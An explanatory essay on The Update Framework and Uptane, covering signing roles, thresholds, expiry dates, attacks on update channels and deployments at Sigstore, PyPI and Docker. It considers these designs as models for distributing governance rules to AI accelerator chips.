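# The Update Framework and Uptane as models for distributing rules to AI chips

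## What an update must prove, and why rules on AI chips would need updating

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for delivering software updates, and Uptane adapts it for cars. Both aim for compromise resilience, which means that if an attacker takes over some of the servers or signing keys, the system should stay safe or fail only in limited ways, and its owners should be able to recover. Work on TUF began in late 2009, drawing on studies of flaws in Linux software installers and on the updater for Tor, an anonymity network.

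More recently, researchers have proposed that AI chips carry rules about which computations they may run, and that governments or other bodies change those rules by sending new ones to chips already in use. The new rules would arrive through an update channel, which consists of the servers, signing keys and procedures used to deliver software or rules to a device. Whoever controlled the channel would control the rules, so it matters which of the protections designed for software and cars would work for it. Judging that requires knowing how a device decides whether to accept an update.

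### Hashes, signatures and firmware

An electronic door lock runs on firmware. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes federal standards for cryptography.) When the company that sells the lock finds a flaw, it publishes a new firmware file, which the lock downloads over the internet. The lock must be able to check that the file came from the company.

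A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or message digest. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), produces 256 bits for a single page or an entire operating system. Nobody can feasibly create a file that matches a given hash or find two files with the same hash, and any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash. A hash therefore identifies one exact file. However, it doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who can replace the file on a server can often replace the hash published beside it.

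A digital signature ties the file to whoever holds a particular key. The company generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key, also called the signing key, secret and stores the public key in every lock at the factory. To release a firmware file M, the company computes the digest H(M) and runs a signing algorithm on the digest and the private key to produce the signature. The lock downloads M and the signature, computes H(M), and runs a verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and the public key. The check fails if someone has altered M or signed it with a different private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) stresses that all of this depends on the secrecy of the private key. Anyone may know the public key, but it must be impossible for anyone except the company to replace it, since an attacker who wrote a new public key into the lock could then sign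 firmware for it.

Signing software is called code signing. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) distinguishes the developer who writes the code, the signer who guards the key, and the verifier, which here is the lock. A valid signature shows that the code has not changed since signing and identifies who controlled it at that moment, but does not show that the code is harmless. The signer should check who submitted the code and whether they had the authority to do so, and may require two or more people to approve it. The lock cannot check whether any of this happened, and it accepts every file whose signature matches its one key.

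### Four attacks on an update

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) say in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that to update safely, a device must be able to authenticate the content of updates, their timeliness, and the repository state (the set of files on offer at a given time). They count an attack as successful if the device installs, or keeps, anything other than the newest version, so an attacker can succeed just by stopping the device from installing a new version.

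The attacker must also be able to answer the device's requests, which may take little effort. Many software projects rely on mirrors, copies of their download server that outside organisations run. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and a fictitious administrator. They leased a server for $200 a month, set out to run official mirrors for five Linux distributions, and concluded that gaining control of an official mirror was trivial. They also studied ten package managers, the programs that fetch and install software, and found that a mirror's operator could compromise users of all ten without holding any signing key. By their estimate, an attacker spending $50 a week on a mirror could compromise between 150 and 1,500 machines a week, depending on the package manager.

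If the device cannot authenticate content, the attacker can write a malicious update and the device will install it as genuine. Three of the ten package managers checked no signatures, so a hostile mirror could serve its own software. The door lock is safe from this attack as long as the company keeps its signing key secret. The remaining attacks are harder to prevent because they use files the company did sign.

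Suppose version 7 of the lock's firmware has a flaw that lets strangers open the door, and the company has just published version 8. An attacker on the network answers each of the lock's requests with last month's reply, which has a genuine signature and lists version 7 as the newest. This is a freeze attack, in which an attacker replays old metadata (small signed files that describe the available updates, including their hashes) so that a device does not learn of a newer update. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, but the company can make the blockage visible by putting an expiry date on the signed metadata and signing new metadata often. The lock then needs a reliable clock, and Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a device's time may keep it from detecting that the metadata has expired.

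Samuel and colleagues surveyed the update systems of their day and found timeliness neglected. None of the systems used signed files to show that information about updates was reasonably fresh. Most either relied on an encrypted connection to the server or did nothing. Ubuntu's package manager, for instance, used signatures to protect the content of packages and the state of the repository, but not timeliness.

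Consistency matters when, for example, the lock has two firmware files, one for the motor and one for the radio, that are safe only in matching versions. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker makes the device combine files that the publisher never released together, such as this year's motor file and a radio file from two years ago. Each file still passes its own signature check. Samuel and colleagues call this a metadata inconsistency attack. Cappos and colleagues found that the package managers YUM and urpmi were open to it in 2008 because they verified each package but not the lists that described the packages. A mirror could offer whichever version of each package suited the attacker. It could also edit the lists so that every package appeared to require a particular flawed package, which a user would then install along with anything else. A signed list of the files that belong together,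 with their hashes, prevents this.

A rollback attack makes a device accept an older version with known flaws. If the lock already runs version 8, the attacker sends it version 7 with the original signature, which is still valid. Samuel and colleagues do not list rollback separately in their classification, but the TUF software they describe rejects any metadata older than the last version it has received. This check does not help against a freeze, in which the device never receives anything older than what it has. It also makes possible a "fast-forward" attack, described in *Security*, The Update Framework's catalogue of attacks. Someone raises the version numbers in the metadata far beyond their true value, so that the device rejects every later, genuine update as a rollback.

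### Stolen keys and misused ones

The company's single key is also a single point of failure. A thief who has copied it and can answer the locks' requests can install anything on them. The company may discover the theft quickly and still have no safe way to revoke the key on the locks, because they accept only messages signed with that key, and the thief can sign messages with it too.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, came close to this in August 2008, when an intruder broke into the server on which staff signed official packages. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on that server, where the intruder might have recorded it. Fedora then moved its users to a new key by sending them a package signed with the old one, a method Samuel and colleagues describe as insecure. If the intruder had obtained the old key, they could have sent users a replacement key the same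 way.

At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux publisher, got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed that the key itself was safe, since it was stored in custom hardware from which nobody could extract it without physical access. That did not protect the machines that might receive those files, because a device can check only whether a signature matches the key, not how the signature was obtained. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key.

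To a device, a stolen signing key and a misused signing server are equivalent. They differ for the publisher, because removing an intruder from the server stops new signatures, whereas a thief can keep using a copied key anywhere. Cooper and colleagues list key theft and the signing of unauthorised code as separate threats. Secure hardware helps prevent theft, but the publisher needs strict control over who may submit code and who approves it to prevent misuse.

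A key's exposure to misuse depends largely on whether it is online or offline. The Update Framework's specification defines online keys as those a server uses to sign automatically, without a person stepping in. An offline key stays on equipment with no network connection, and somebody has to fetch it to sign. By the specification's definition of online keys, a key inside secure hardware is still online if the server attached to it automatically signs whatever it receives.

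Offline keys are much safer than online ones but much less convenient. The door-lock company can take a key out of a safe four times a year to approve new firmware, but it can hardly do so every day to sign a fresh statement of which version is newest. The daily statements call for an online key, while firmware approval is safer with an offline one, so a company with only one key has to sacrifice either timeliness or the safety of its firmware. Samuel and colleagues treat the risk of a key as the probability of its compromise multiplied by the impact. They concede that neither factor can be measured well, and argue that where a key could do great harm, its owner should store and use it in ways that make compromise less likely. TUF makes this principle a requirement, so a device must not ultimately depend on online keys for its trust in the files it installs. The framework meets this requirement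 by dividing the signing among several roles with separate keys.

### Rules on an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) presents accelerators as a natural place to attach guarantees about AI development, because developers of the most advanced models need very large numbers of them, housed in data centres, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. The paper's proposal, FlexHEG, would add a second processor that checks the accelerator's work against a ruleset, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of possible rules. A chip could refuse to run computations above a certain size without an unexpired licence, or stop working if it could not confirm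 that it was near a trusted landmark. It could also require that any model trained with more than a set number of operations include particular safety features. Such rules would have to change during the life of the chip, because AI methods change and nobody can list the risks in advance. Updates would let states respond to new problems without negotiating a new treaty or replacing the hardware each time.

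The authority to issue those updates would itself be a target. Someone who captured it could switch the guarantees off or impose restrictions that crippled a rival's data centres. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several parties to approve an update, partly to prevent such sabotage of a rival. The power to refuse an update is also valuable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on many chips and then withholds its signature from any change to the ruleset, so that the rules still bind everyone else. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should hold the authority, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and they acknowledge that a worldwide regime could be badly abused.

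Chips would therefore need everything the door lock needs, under harder conditions. Samuel and colleagues assume that the attacker sits between the device and its publisher, and that the publisher's internal procedures are secure. Neither assumption is safe for AI chips. A data centre operator has physical access to its own machines, and may have a motive to freeze them if it prefers last year's rules. The publisher may be a group of states that distrust one another, and any of them might try to obtain signatures for a ruleset that the others would have rejected.

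## The Update Framework: separate signing roles, thresholds and expiry dates

### From Tor's updater to TUF

By the late 2000s a full installation of Tor could contain five or more separately configured programs, and the project had no automatic way to update them. It signed its packages, but few users checked the signatures, so an updater would have to check them automatically. Mathewson, one of Tor's developers, reported in 2009 that people who downloaded the Mac OS X version seemed the most careful, yet only about 7% of them also downloaded the signature files.

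The Tor Project's *Glider*, a draft specification from September 2008, set out an early design. A few trusted administrators would hold root keys and use them only to sign a list of all the other keys and what each could sign. The list would be valid only if a minimum number of root keys, called the threshold, had signed it. Volunteers who built packages would each have a key for their own packages. A server would keep one key online and use it every 15 minutes to sign a timestamp file with the hashes of the latest key list and software bundles. Users' computers would accept a timestamp up to six hours old.

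In December 2008 another Tor developer, Roger Dingledine, discussed with Justin Samuel and Justin Cappos what a thief could do with the timestamp key. Because the timestamp listed the other files directly, the thief could pair a key list from one date with a software bundle from another. A computer installing Tor for the first time, with no earlier versions to compare, might accept a package 18 months out of date. *Thandy attacks / suggestions* (Samuel, 2008) proposed adding a file that would list the current versions and be signed with a better protected key. The timestamp would contain only the hash of that file, so a thief with the timestamp key could at worst show users the repository as it had really stood at some recent moment.

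The Tor Project released the updater in 2009 under the name Thandy. Samuel, Cappos, Mathewson and Dingledine then reworked the design so that any software project could use it, and published the result, TUF, in the 2010 paper on surviving key compromise. Samuel's extra file, called "release" in that paper, is now called "snapshot" in the current specification. TUF finds, downloads and checks updates but, according to its *Overview*, leaves installing them to the program that uses it.

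### Four roles and their keys

A role in TUF is a named signing duty with its own keys and limited authority. TUF's specification requires four roles: root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. Each role signs a metadata file that has a version number and an expiry date.

The root role signs a file that lists the public keys of all four roles, including its own, and the threshold for each. A device leaves the factory with a copy of this file. Anyone who controls enough root keys can appoint new signers to every other role, so the holders keep these keys offline and use them as rarely as possible. The root file also stays valid the longest, because every renewal means taking the keys out of storage. Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects.

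The targets role signs a list of the files that devices may install, with the length and hash of each, rather than the files themselves. Its keys also belong offline, but signing every new release exposes them more often than the root keys. Samuel and colleagues recommend an expiry time close to the expected gap between releases. The door-lock company that publishes firmware four times a year might choose four months to allow for delays.

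The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all targets metadata, which prevents mix-and-match attacks. The specification recommends storing the role's keys offline too, but Samuel and colleagues accept that some projects will sign the snapshot automatically. A snapshot should not remain valid for much longer than the usual interval between changes to the targets metadata.

Finally, the timestamp role signs a very small file containing the version number and hash of the current snapshot. A server signs a new file at short intervals, so the key has to be online. Each file should expire as soon as the distribution network allows. If mirrors copy the repository once a day, a timestamp must last at least one or two days. The key can still be kept off the public web server. In the same exchange as Samuel's proposal, Dingledine (2008) suggested generating timestamps on a separate,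 well-secured computer and copying them to the repository. The 2010 paper gives similar advice for all automated signing.

TUF's *Roles and metadata* gives two reasons for keeping the timestamp and the snapshot separate. Devices download the timestamp very often, so it should be small, whereas the snapshot grows with the number of lists it covers. A project can also use different keys for each file, keeping the snapshot keys offline while a server signs timestamps.

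### Delegation

The holders of the targets role can delegate part of their duty by listing in their metadata another role's public keys, a threshold and a pattern for the names of the files that role may sign. Suppose an outside supplier writes the lock's radio firmware. The company could let any two of the supplier's three keys sign files whose names begin with "radio/". If the supplier signed a motor file, the locks would reject it. The supplier could in turn delegate to a team for each radio model, but only for files whose names begin with "radio/", because the lock checks a file's name against the pattern of every role in the chain.

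The Tor Project (2011) considered a similar division in a proposal to rebuild Thandy on TUF's roles. The browser bundle and the encryption library OpenSSL would each have had a separate pair of keys, and both keys in a pair would have had to sign. Someone who stole the OpenSSL pair could not have approved a new browser.

Delegation limits the damage from a stolen key, but it does not require both parties to approve a file. The company can still sign radio files itself, so either the company or the supplier can approve a radio file without the other. A project that wants approval from several parties needs a signature threshold within one role, or several roles that must all sign.

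If two delegations cover the same file name, the lock follows the one listed first in the company's metadata. The company can mark a delegation as "terminating", so that if the supplier lists no file of that name, the lock stops searching instead of accepting one from a delegate further down the list. To end a delegation, the company signs new metadata that leaves it out.

### How a device checks an update

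Suppose a lock has been offline for some months. It stores root version 3, timestamp version 410, snapshot version 61 and targets version 12, and runs firmware version 7. The company has since published root versions 4 and 5, and its server now offers timestamp version 530, snapshot version 62, targets version 13 and firmware version 8. When the lock reconnects, it records the time and uses it for every expiry check in the session, so no file expires halfway through.

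The lock updates the root file first, since that file contains the keys for checking all the others. It requests root version 4 and checks that a threshold of the keys listed in version 3 and a threshold of those listed in version 4 have signed it. If version 3 requires two signatures and version 4 requires three, the file needs at least two from the old list and three from the new one. Requiring the old keys' signatures prevents an arbitrary-software attack, in which an attacker offers a root file that lists their own keys and then signs whatever they like. The new keys' signatures confirm that the incoming holders can sign, so the company cannot accidentally hand control to keys that nobody can use.

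The version number must be exactly 4, or the lock reports a rollback attack. The lock saves version 4, uses it to check version 5 in the same way, and requests version 6. When the server has no version 6, the lock checks whether version 5 has expired, which would suggest a freeze attack. It ignores the expiry dates of versions 3 and 4, so a lock that has spent years in a warehouse can still update to the latest version, provided the company keeps every old root file on its server.

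Programmers can easily make mistakes when implementing this chain. The security advisory *GHSA-f8mr-jv2c-v8mg* describes a flaw in TUF's own client software that let an attacker serve a series of root files, the last of which was not properly signed, and so control later updates. While investigating, the developers found that the client also failed to check each new root file against the threshold of its new keys. They have fixed both faults.

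Next the lock downloads the timestamp. The file's length is not known in advance, so the lock stops downloading at a preset limit, which defeats an endless data attack (a server sending data until the device runs out of memory). It checks the signature against the key in root version 5. The timestamp's version number must be higher than 410, and the snapshot version it lists must be no lower than 61. If either number is lower than the one it is checked against, that indicates a rollback. If the timestamp is still version 410, nothing has changed and the lock stops there. An expired timestamp suggests a freeze.

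The lock then fetches snapshot 62. Its hash and version number must match those in the timestamp, which prevents an attacker from pairing a new timestamp with an old snapshot. The lock also checks the snapshot's signatures and expiry date, and compares it with the stored snapshot, version 61. Every targets list in version 61 must still appear in version 62, with a version number at least as high, or the lock reports a rollback.

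The lock checks targets version 13 in much the same way. The snapshot must list that version, and if it also includes a hash, which the specification makes optional, the hash must match. A threshold of the targets keys must have signed the targets file, and the file must not have expired. The lock then looks up its firmware in the targets list, searching delegated lists if necessary. It downloads no more data than the listed length and passes the firmware to the installer only if its hash matches the listed one. If any check fails, the lock abandons the update and reports the failure, but it must be able to try again later.

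All these version numbers belong to the metadata. TUF treats the firmware as a file with a name, a length and a hash. If the holders of the targets keys published version 14 of their list with the old firmware 7 in it, every check would pass. A device that must never return to older firmware therefore needs its own additional check.

TUF also allows recovery from a fast-forward attack, such as when a thief with the timestamp key signs a timestamp numbered one billion. The owners publish a root file with a new timestamp key. Whenever a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, the lock deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot, so it can accept lower version numbers again.

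### What stolen keys allow

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker who can answer the device's requests gains by capturing each combination of roles. Capturing a role means getting enough of its keys to meet its threshold. To gauge the effects, suppose the lock company's timestamp expires after one day, its snapshot after two weeks, its targets metadata after four months and its root file after two years.

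An attacker who controls only the timestamp role can freeze the lock's updates by signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot. The freeze ends when that snapshot expires, within two weeks. The attacker cannot install malicious software or combine files from different dates.

If the attacker also captures the snapshot role, a freeze can last until the targets metadata expires, up to four months. The attacker can then mix and match lists, for example by pairing the company's newest list with an old one from the radio supplier. Each list is genuine and unexpired, so the lock could install versions that do not work safely together. The lock still cannot install anything that the targets role, or one of its delegates, never approved.

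An attacker needs the keys for the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles to install malicious software, and with all three can also freeze the lock until the root file expires. The snapshot and targets keys are useless without the timestamp key, because the lock accepts a snapshot only if the timestamp lists it. An attacker with only the timestamp and targets keys can freeze the lock but cannot install malicious software, because they cannot get a forged targets list into a signed snapshot.

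An attacker who captures the root role can sign a root file that assigns their own keys to the other three roles. They can then publish malicious software, freeze devices or mix files, and no expiry date will stop them.

On this analysis, stealing the targets keys alone poses no immediate threat, but that depends on how the company runs the other roles. If one server automatically signs both snapshots and timestamps, an intruder on that server controls both roles. If the server automatically signs a snapshot for any properly signed list, someone with the targets keys might not even need to break in. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that with automated signing, the targets role may have almost full responsibility for what devices install. TUF protects devices well when an attacker takes over the server but the targets keys are offline. The attacker can then delay updates and perhaps mix old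 ones, but cannot write new ones.

### Revoking keys

In TUF, the root role replaces the other three roles' keys by signing a new root file that leaves out the old keys, so the owners don't have to rely on a suspect key the way Fedora did. The root role can also replace its own keys if the thief has fewer than a threshold of them and enough of the old keys remain usable. Samuel and colleagues call this explicit revocation, because somebody has to tell the devices to stop accepting a key. A delegated role loses its authority when the delegating role removes the delegated role's keys, or when someone higher in the chain revokes the delegating role.

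Implicit revocation needs no message because authority lapses when some condition is met. In TUF, that condition is the expiry date passing. Expiry is a backstop, since an attacker who controls the connection can withhold a new root file without having any keys. The lock would then keep using the old root file, with the revoked keys in it, until that file expired.

Root files usually last a long time, so this protection can be weak. A draft change to *The Update Framework Specification* (2026) proposes that operators replace every timestamp key whenever they publish a new root file. A lock without the new root file could not verify timestamps signed with the new keys, so it would detect the problem when its last valid timestamp expired, within a day or so instead of two years. Someone who had stolen the old timestamp keys could still sign new timestamps that the lock would accept. The snapshot's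 expiry date would then limit the delay, as long as the snapshot keys were safe.

Expiry dates also require steady work from the repository's owner. If the lock company closed down, or its timestamp server failed for longer than a day, its locks could no longer accept updates even though nobody had attacked them. TUF leaves the device's response to the surrounding software. A lock might warn its owner and keep running its current firmware.

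Replacing keys regularly, even when nobody suspects a theft, makes thresholds more effective. If the threshold is three keys, an attacker who steals one this year and another next year has two of the three they need. If the owners replace all the keys between the thefts, only one of the stolen keys still works.

### Choosing a threshold

A k-of-n threshold means that at least k of n listed keys must sign. The device counts each key once, however many signatures it has made. The threshold must be at least 1, but GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-fphv-w9fq-2525* (2026) reports that go-tuf, an implementation in the programming language Go, accepted a threshold of zero, so a file with no valid signatures could pass. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) then amended the specification to explicitly require a positive number.

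If each key has the same chance p of theft, and each theft is independent of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least k of n keys is the sum of C(n,i) × pⁱ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n. C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. With five keys, a threshold of three and a 5% chance of theft for each key, there are three terms:

- exactly three keys stolen: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
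- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12%, or one chance in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key.

A higher threshold makes forgery harder but makes it easier to block legitimate updates. If k of n keys must sign, forging an update takes k keys, while n−k+1 unavailable keys are enough to block one because fewer than k remain. With a threshold of four out of five, two unavailable keys are enough. A key becomes unavailable if its holder loses it, refuses to sign or is forbidden by a court to use it. A thief who copies a key does not block updates, because its owner can still sign with it. The table below assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of becoming unavailable.

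| Threshold | Keys needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Missing keys needed to block | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and say that even 2-of-2 gives small projects some protection. On the same assumptions, 2-of-2 reduces the chance of forgery to 0.25% but raises the chance of blockage to almost 10%. Blockage is particularly serious for the root role, because without enough old keys nobody can sign the next root file, and devices will stop accepting updates when the current one expires. Samuel and colleagues consider a single key sufficient for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role, where a stolen key does little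 immediate damage.

These probabilities assume that each key is stolen independently. Suppose the company stores two of its five keys in one safe, and there is a 5% chance that a thief opens it. The chance that the thief collects three keys rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. With three keys in that safe, it rises to 5%, the same as for a single key. Samuel and colleagues warn small organisations that keys stored together are only as secure as one key, and recommend using separate computers and different passwords.

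A flaw in shared software can also compromise several keys at once, even if they are kept far apart. If there is a 1% chance that every holder uses a key generator with the same serious flaw, the chance of forgery is at least 1%, however well they guard the keys. Tor came close to this in 2008. Its network depended on six directory authorities, servers that vote on a signed description of the network, and a majority had to agree. A flaw in the version of OpenSSL distributed with Debian Linux made some keys predictable. At least three of the six had weak keys, a number that Dingledine (2008), in *Tor security advisory*, called "uncomfortably close" to a majority. Samuel and colleagues suggest guarding against such flaws by using different types of keys and generating them with different software libraries.

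Key holders can also lack independence because they answer to the same authority. Five employees of one company may all obey the same manager, and five companies in one country may all have to obey the same court. States might hold the keys for chip rules, and a common allegiance among them could weaken independence as much as common software.

### What TUF does not protect

Samuel and colleagues leave a project's internal processes out of TUF's scope, so an intruder who alters the source code or the build server may get the staff to sign the result in good faith. Every device will then accept it, as happened to customers of the software company SolarWinds in 2020. The Tor Project had considered a partial defence in *Glider*, in which several people would build the same package and each sign it if their files were identical. This would stop someone who had stolen one builder's key, but not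 someone who had altered the source code, because everyone would build the same malicious file. TUF also does not compare what different devices receive. Someone with enough keys could sign one update for most devices and another for a chosen few, and both would pass every check.

Setting a lock's clock back defeats the expiry dates but not the version checks, so the lock would still refuse anything older than what it had stored. A new lock has stored only what it left the factory with, and Dingledine noted that on a new installation with the wrong time, an attacker could choose which versions it accepted. Setting the clock forward makes valid files appear to have expired, so updates stop. *Glider* observed that many users' computers had badly wrong clocks and suggested a setting for them. Such a setting would have to relax the expiry checks, which would weaken the protection against freezing.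 TUF's specification still lists support for wrong clocks as an open question.

If an attacker captures the root role, the owners cannot recover through TUF alone. The owners and the attacker can both sign root files that meet the threshold, and a device cannot tell whose files are genuine. Samuel and colleagues say that the owners need another trusted channel to replace the keys, such as a technician who visits each lock or a recall to the factory. Even that may not be enough, because the attacker may already have installed malicious software on the affected devices. The specification advises owners to assume that this has happened, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

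## TUF in use: Python packages, Sigstore and Docker

Three large software projects have tried to use TUF, with different results. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, still depends on it in 2026. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which most Python users install packages, accepted a plan for TUF in 2020 but never fully implemented it. Docker, which distributes ready-to-run software packages called container images, used TUF for more than ten years and will shut down its TUF service on 8 December 2026.

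### Sigstore's key holders

Sigstore lets developers sign software without guarding a long-lived key. One of its services issues a short-lived certificate tied to the developer's online identity, and another records the signature in a public log. Anyone checking a signature needs those services' genuine public keys and, according to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, gets them through TUF. Sigstore's TUF repository therefore contains a handful of keys and certificates, not the software that developers sign.

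CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) set out Sigstore's plan for its root keys. Sigstore chose five experienced community members, from different industries and companies, to each hold one key on a hardware device. By default, three of the five must sign both the root file and the targets file. Because the same keys serve both roles, anyone who obtained three of them would control both. Sigstore also has to take root keys out of storage to sign every new targets file.

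The holders originally signed in sessions called ceremonies. According to Sigstore's instructions, the community first elected a conductor and listed the files to sign. The holders registered their keys, then signed the root and targets files. The project signed the snapshot and timestamp files with online keys and published the result. Each holder needed a computer with the right programming tools and a USB port for the hardware key. Sigstore warned them not to rely on a remote connection. The project kept a separate folder for ceremonies that had failed.

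*Rewriting root signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) describes how Sigstore spent a year replacing this process with TUF-on-CI, which automates much of the work of maintaining a TUF repository. People still have to hold the root keys, and they may change jobs or lose interest. In January 2023 a contributor asked Sigstore to consider term limits for keyholders.

Even a properly signed root file can cause an outage. Sigstore warned users that its next root file would follow the latest TUF specification, and that versions of its signing program, Cosign, from before August 2023 might not be able to load it. After the change, builds failed with the error "invalid key" for users of SLSA, a project that helps developers show how they built their software. In SLSA's *"Generate builder" and "Run sigstore/cosign-installer" steps failing*, one user reported that the fault had hit all their builds within two hours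 and was delaying a release. Installing a newer Cosign fixed the problem. The builds had failed because the old programs could not read the new format, not because of an expired key or an attack. Such incompatibility is a particular danger for devices that stay in use for many years.

### The two proposals for PyPI

Anyone can publish on PyPI, and developers expect their files to be available at once. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files that year, too many for people to approve with offline keys. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a Python Enhancement Proposal, therefore suggested that PyPI's servers sign each upload automatically. At least two people would have to sign the root file. The targets role would use offline keys to delegate the packages to roles with an online key. Administrators would destroy the offline targets keys immediately after use so that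 nobody could steal them.

This would protect users from dishonest mirrors and from attackers on the networks that deliver PyPI's files, but not from an intruder on PyPI itself, who could use the online key to approve malicious packages. *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) addressed that weakness by having developers sign their own packages. PyPI would use an online key to list a new project's keys immediately, and administrators would move them, perhaps monthly, to a list signed offline. After that, an intruder would also need the developer's key to forge an update.

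PEP 480 would require more work from developers, and its protection has gaps because most packages depend on others, and an attacker can reach the user through a single unsigned dependency. PEP 480 expects few developers to sign if they have to manage keys by hand, so it suggests tools that would create a key from a second password and sign automatically.

### How much metadata users must download

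TUF's lists grow with the number of files. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype in 2010 for more than 8,000 Python libraries, and its snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. By August 2013, a single list of PyPI's roughly 220,000 files would have taken up 42 MB. PEP 458 divides the files among 16,384 lists according to the hash of each file's name, so the user's computer can calculate the hash and download only the list it needs. With the 2.3 million files PyPI had in 2019, each list would cover about 139 files. PEP 458 estimates that metadata would add 5–9% to the size of an average download for returning users and 69% for new ones.

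Downloading fewer lists makes rollback harder to detect. If an intruder on PyPI offers an old, vulnerable version of a package that the user has never installed, the user's computer has no previously downloaded version to compare it with. TUF's original design solved this by downloading the metadata for every project on each visit.

*Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) describes a method that uses less bandwidth. The repository signs a snapshot containing only the version number of each project's metadata. The user's computer compares this snapshot with the last one it received, as the door lock does. It can then detect a rollback of any project while downloading metadata only for the package the user wants. To estimate bandwidth use, the researchers used a month of PyPI's download records from 2014, which covered almost 70 million requests. The average package was 660 KB.

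| Method | First visit | Return after a month | Return after PyPI recovers from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package signatures only | 0.6 KB | 0.02 KB | No recovery procedure |
| Mercury | 319 KB | 23 KB | 320 KB |
| Mercury with hashes | 2.4 MB | 156 KB | 2.4 MB |
| Original TUF | 20 MB | 2.1 MB | 2.3 MB |

TUF has since adopted Mercury's approach, so its snapshots must list version numbers but need not include hashes. Without the hashes, an attacker who runs a mirror and has stolen a developer's key can substitute a forged list with the same version number, and clients cannot detect the change from the snapshot. An update channel for a few chip rulesets would have so little metadata that it could easily include the hashes.

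Mercury also cannot stop an intruder from hiding versions released since the user's last visit. The researchers suggested that administrators sign a snapshot with offline keys about once a month, so that an intruder could not present versions older than those in the snapshot. Docker and Flynn, another early user of TUF, decided against it. They considered the offline keys too much work, and some people feared that users would think they were under attack if an administrator forgot to sign.

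### Why PyPI chose something else

The message *PEP 480 status, getting it ready to be reopened for discussion* says that the Python community discussed both proposals from 2013 to 2018 without reaching a clear consensus. The Python Software Foundation later found money for PEP 458, but some people doubted that it addressed the right threat. In the discussion thread *PEP 458: Secure PyPI downloads with package signing*, one participant pointed out that every malicious package they knew of had come through a legitimate upload. PyPI would sign such a package like any other. A member of Python's security response team added that nobody was known to have corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way TUF would detect. That is a fair objection to prioritizing PEP 458, although the lack of past attacks is weak evidence of how much damage the first one would do.

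Implementing PEP 458 also proved difficult. De Araujo, Lock and Pühringer halved the code and reduced the offline roles from two to one, but still judged it a drastic change to PyPI's software that its maintainers would struggle to review and maintain. They therefore built a separate service to manage the TUF metadata, and in 2024 developers submitted a series of changes to PyPI's code to connect the two. EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024), a summary of a July conference talk, confirmed that PEP 458 was not yet in production. In February 2026 its official status was still "Accepted" rather than "Final", and PyPI's review of its security work in 2025 did not mention TUF. PEP 480 was still a draft in August 2026.

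Meanwhile, PyPI adopted two other protections. With trusted publishing, a project registers the automated process that builds its releases, and PyPI accepts uploads from that process without a long-lived password that someone could steal. PyPI then introduced attestations, signed statements about where a file came from (PyPI 2024). Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that they let outsiders check which process published a file. Sigstore provides the signatures, and projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce them automatically. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, and 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation. These protections required almost no work from developers, whereas PEP 480 would have given them keys to manage.

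Attestations identify the process that published a file, but they do not replace TUF, because they do not show that the file is the newest version and so cannot prevent a freeze or a rollback. An attacker who takes over the process can also publish through it. After attackers compromised the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx in 2026, PyPI began to reject new files for any release more than 14 days old, as LWN.net reported in *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. This prevents someone with a stolen credential from adding malicious files to old releases. PyPI still benefits from TUF indirectly, because anyone who checks an attestation needs Sigstore's public keys, which Sigstore distributes through TUF.

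### Docker Content Trust

Docker introduced Docker Content Trust in 2015 so that users could check who had published an image and whether anyone had altered it. It ran on Notary, an early implementation of TUF. Users had to turn it on themselves, and Docker (2025) reported that by July 2025 fewer than 0.05% of downloads from its public library used it.

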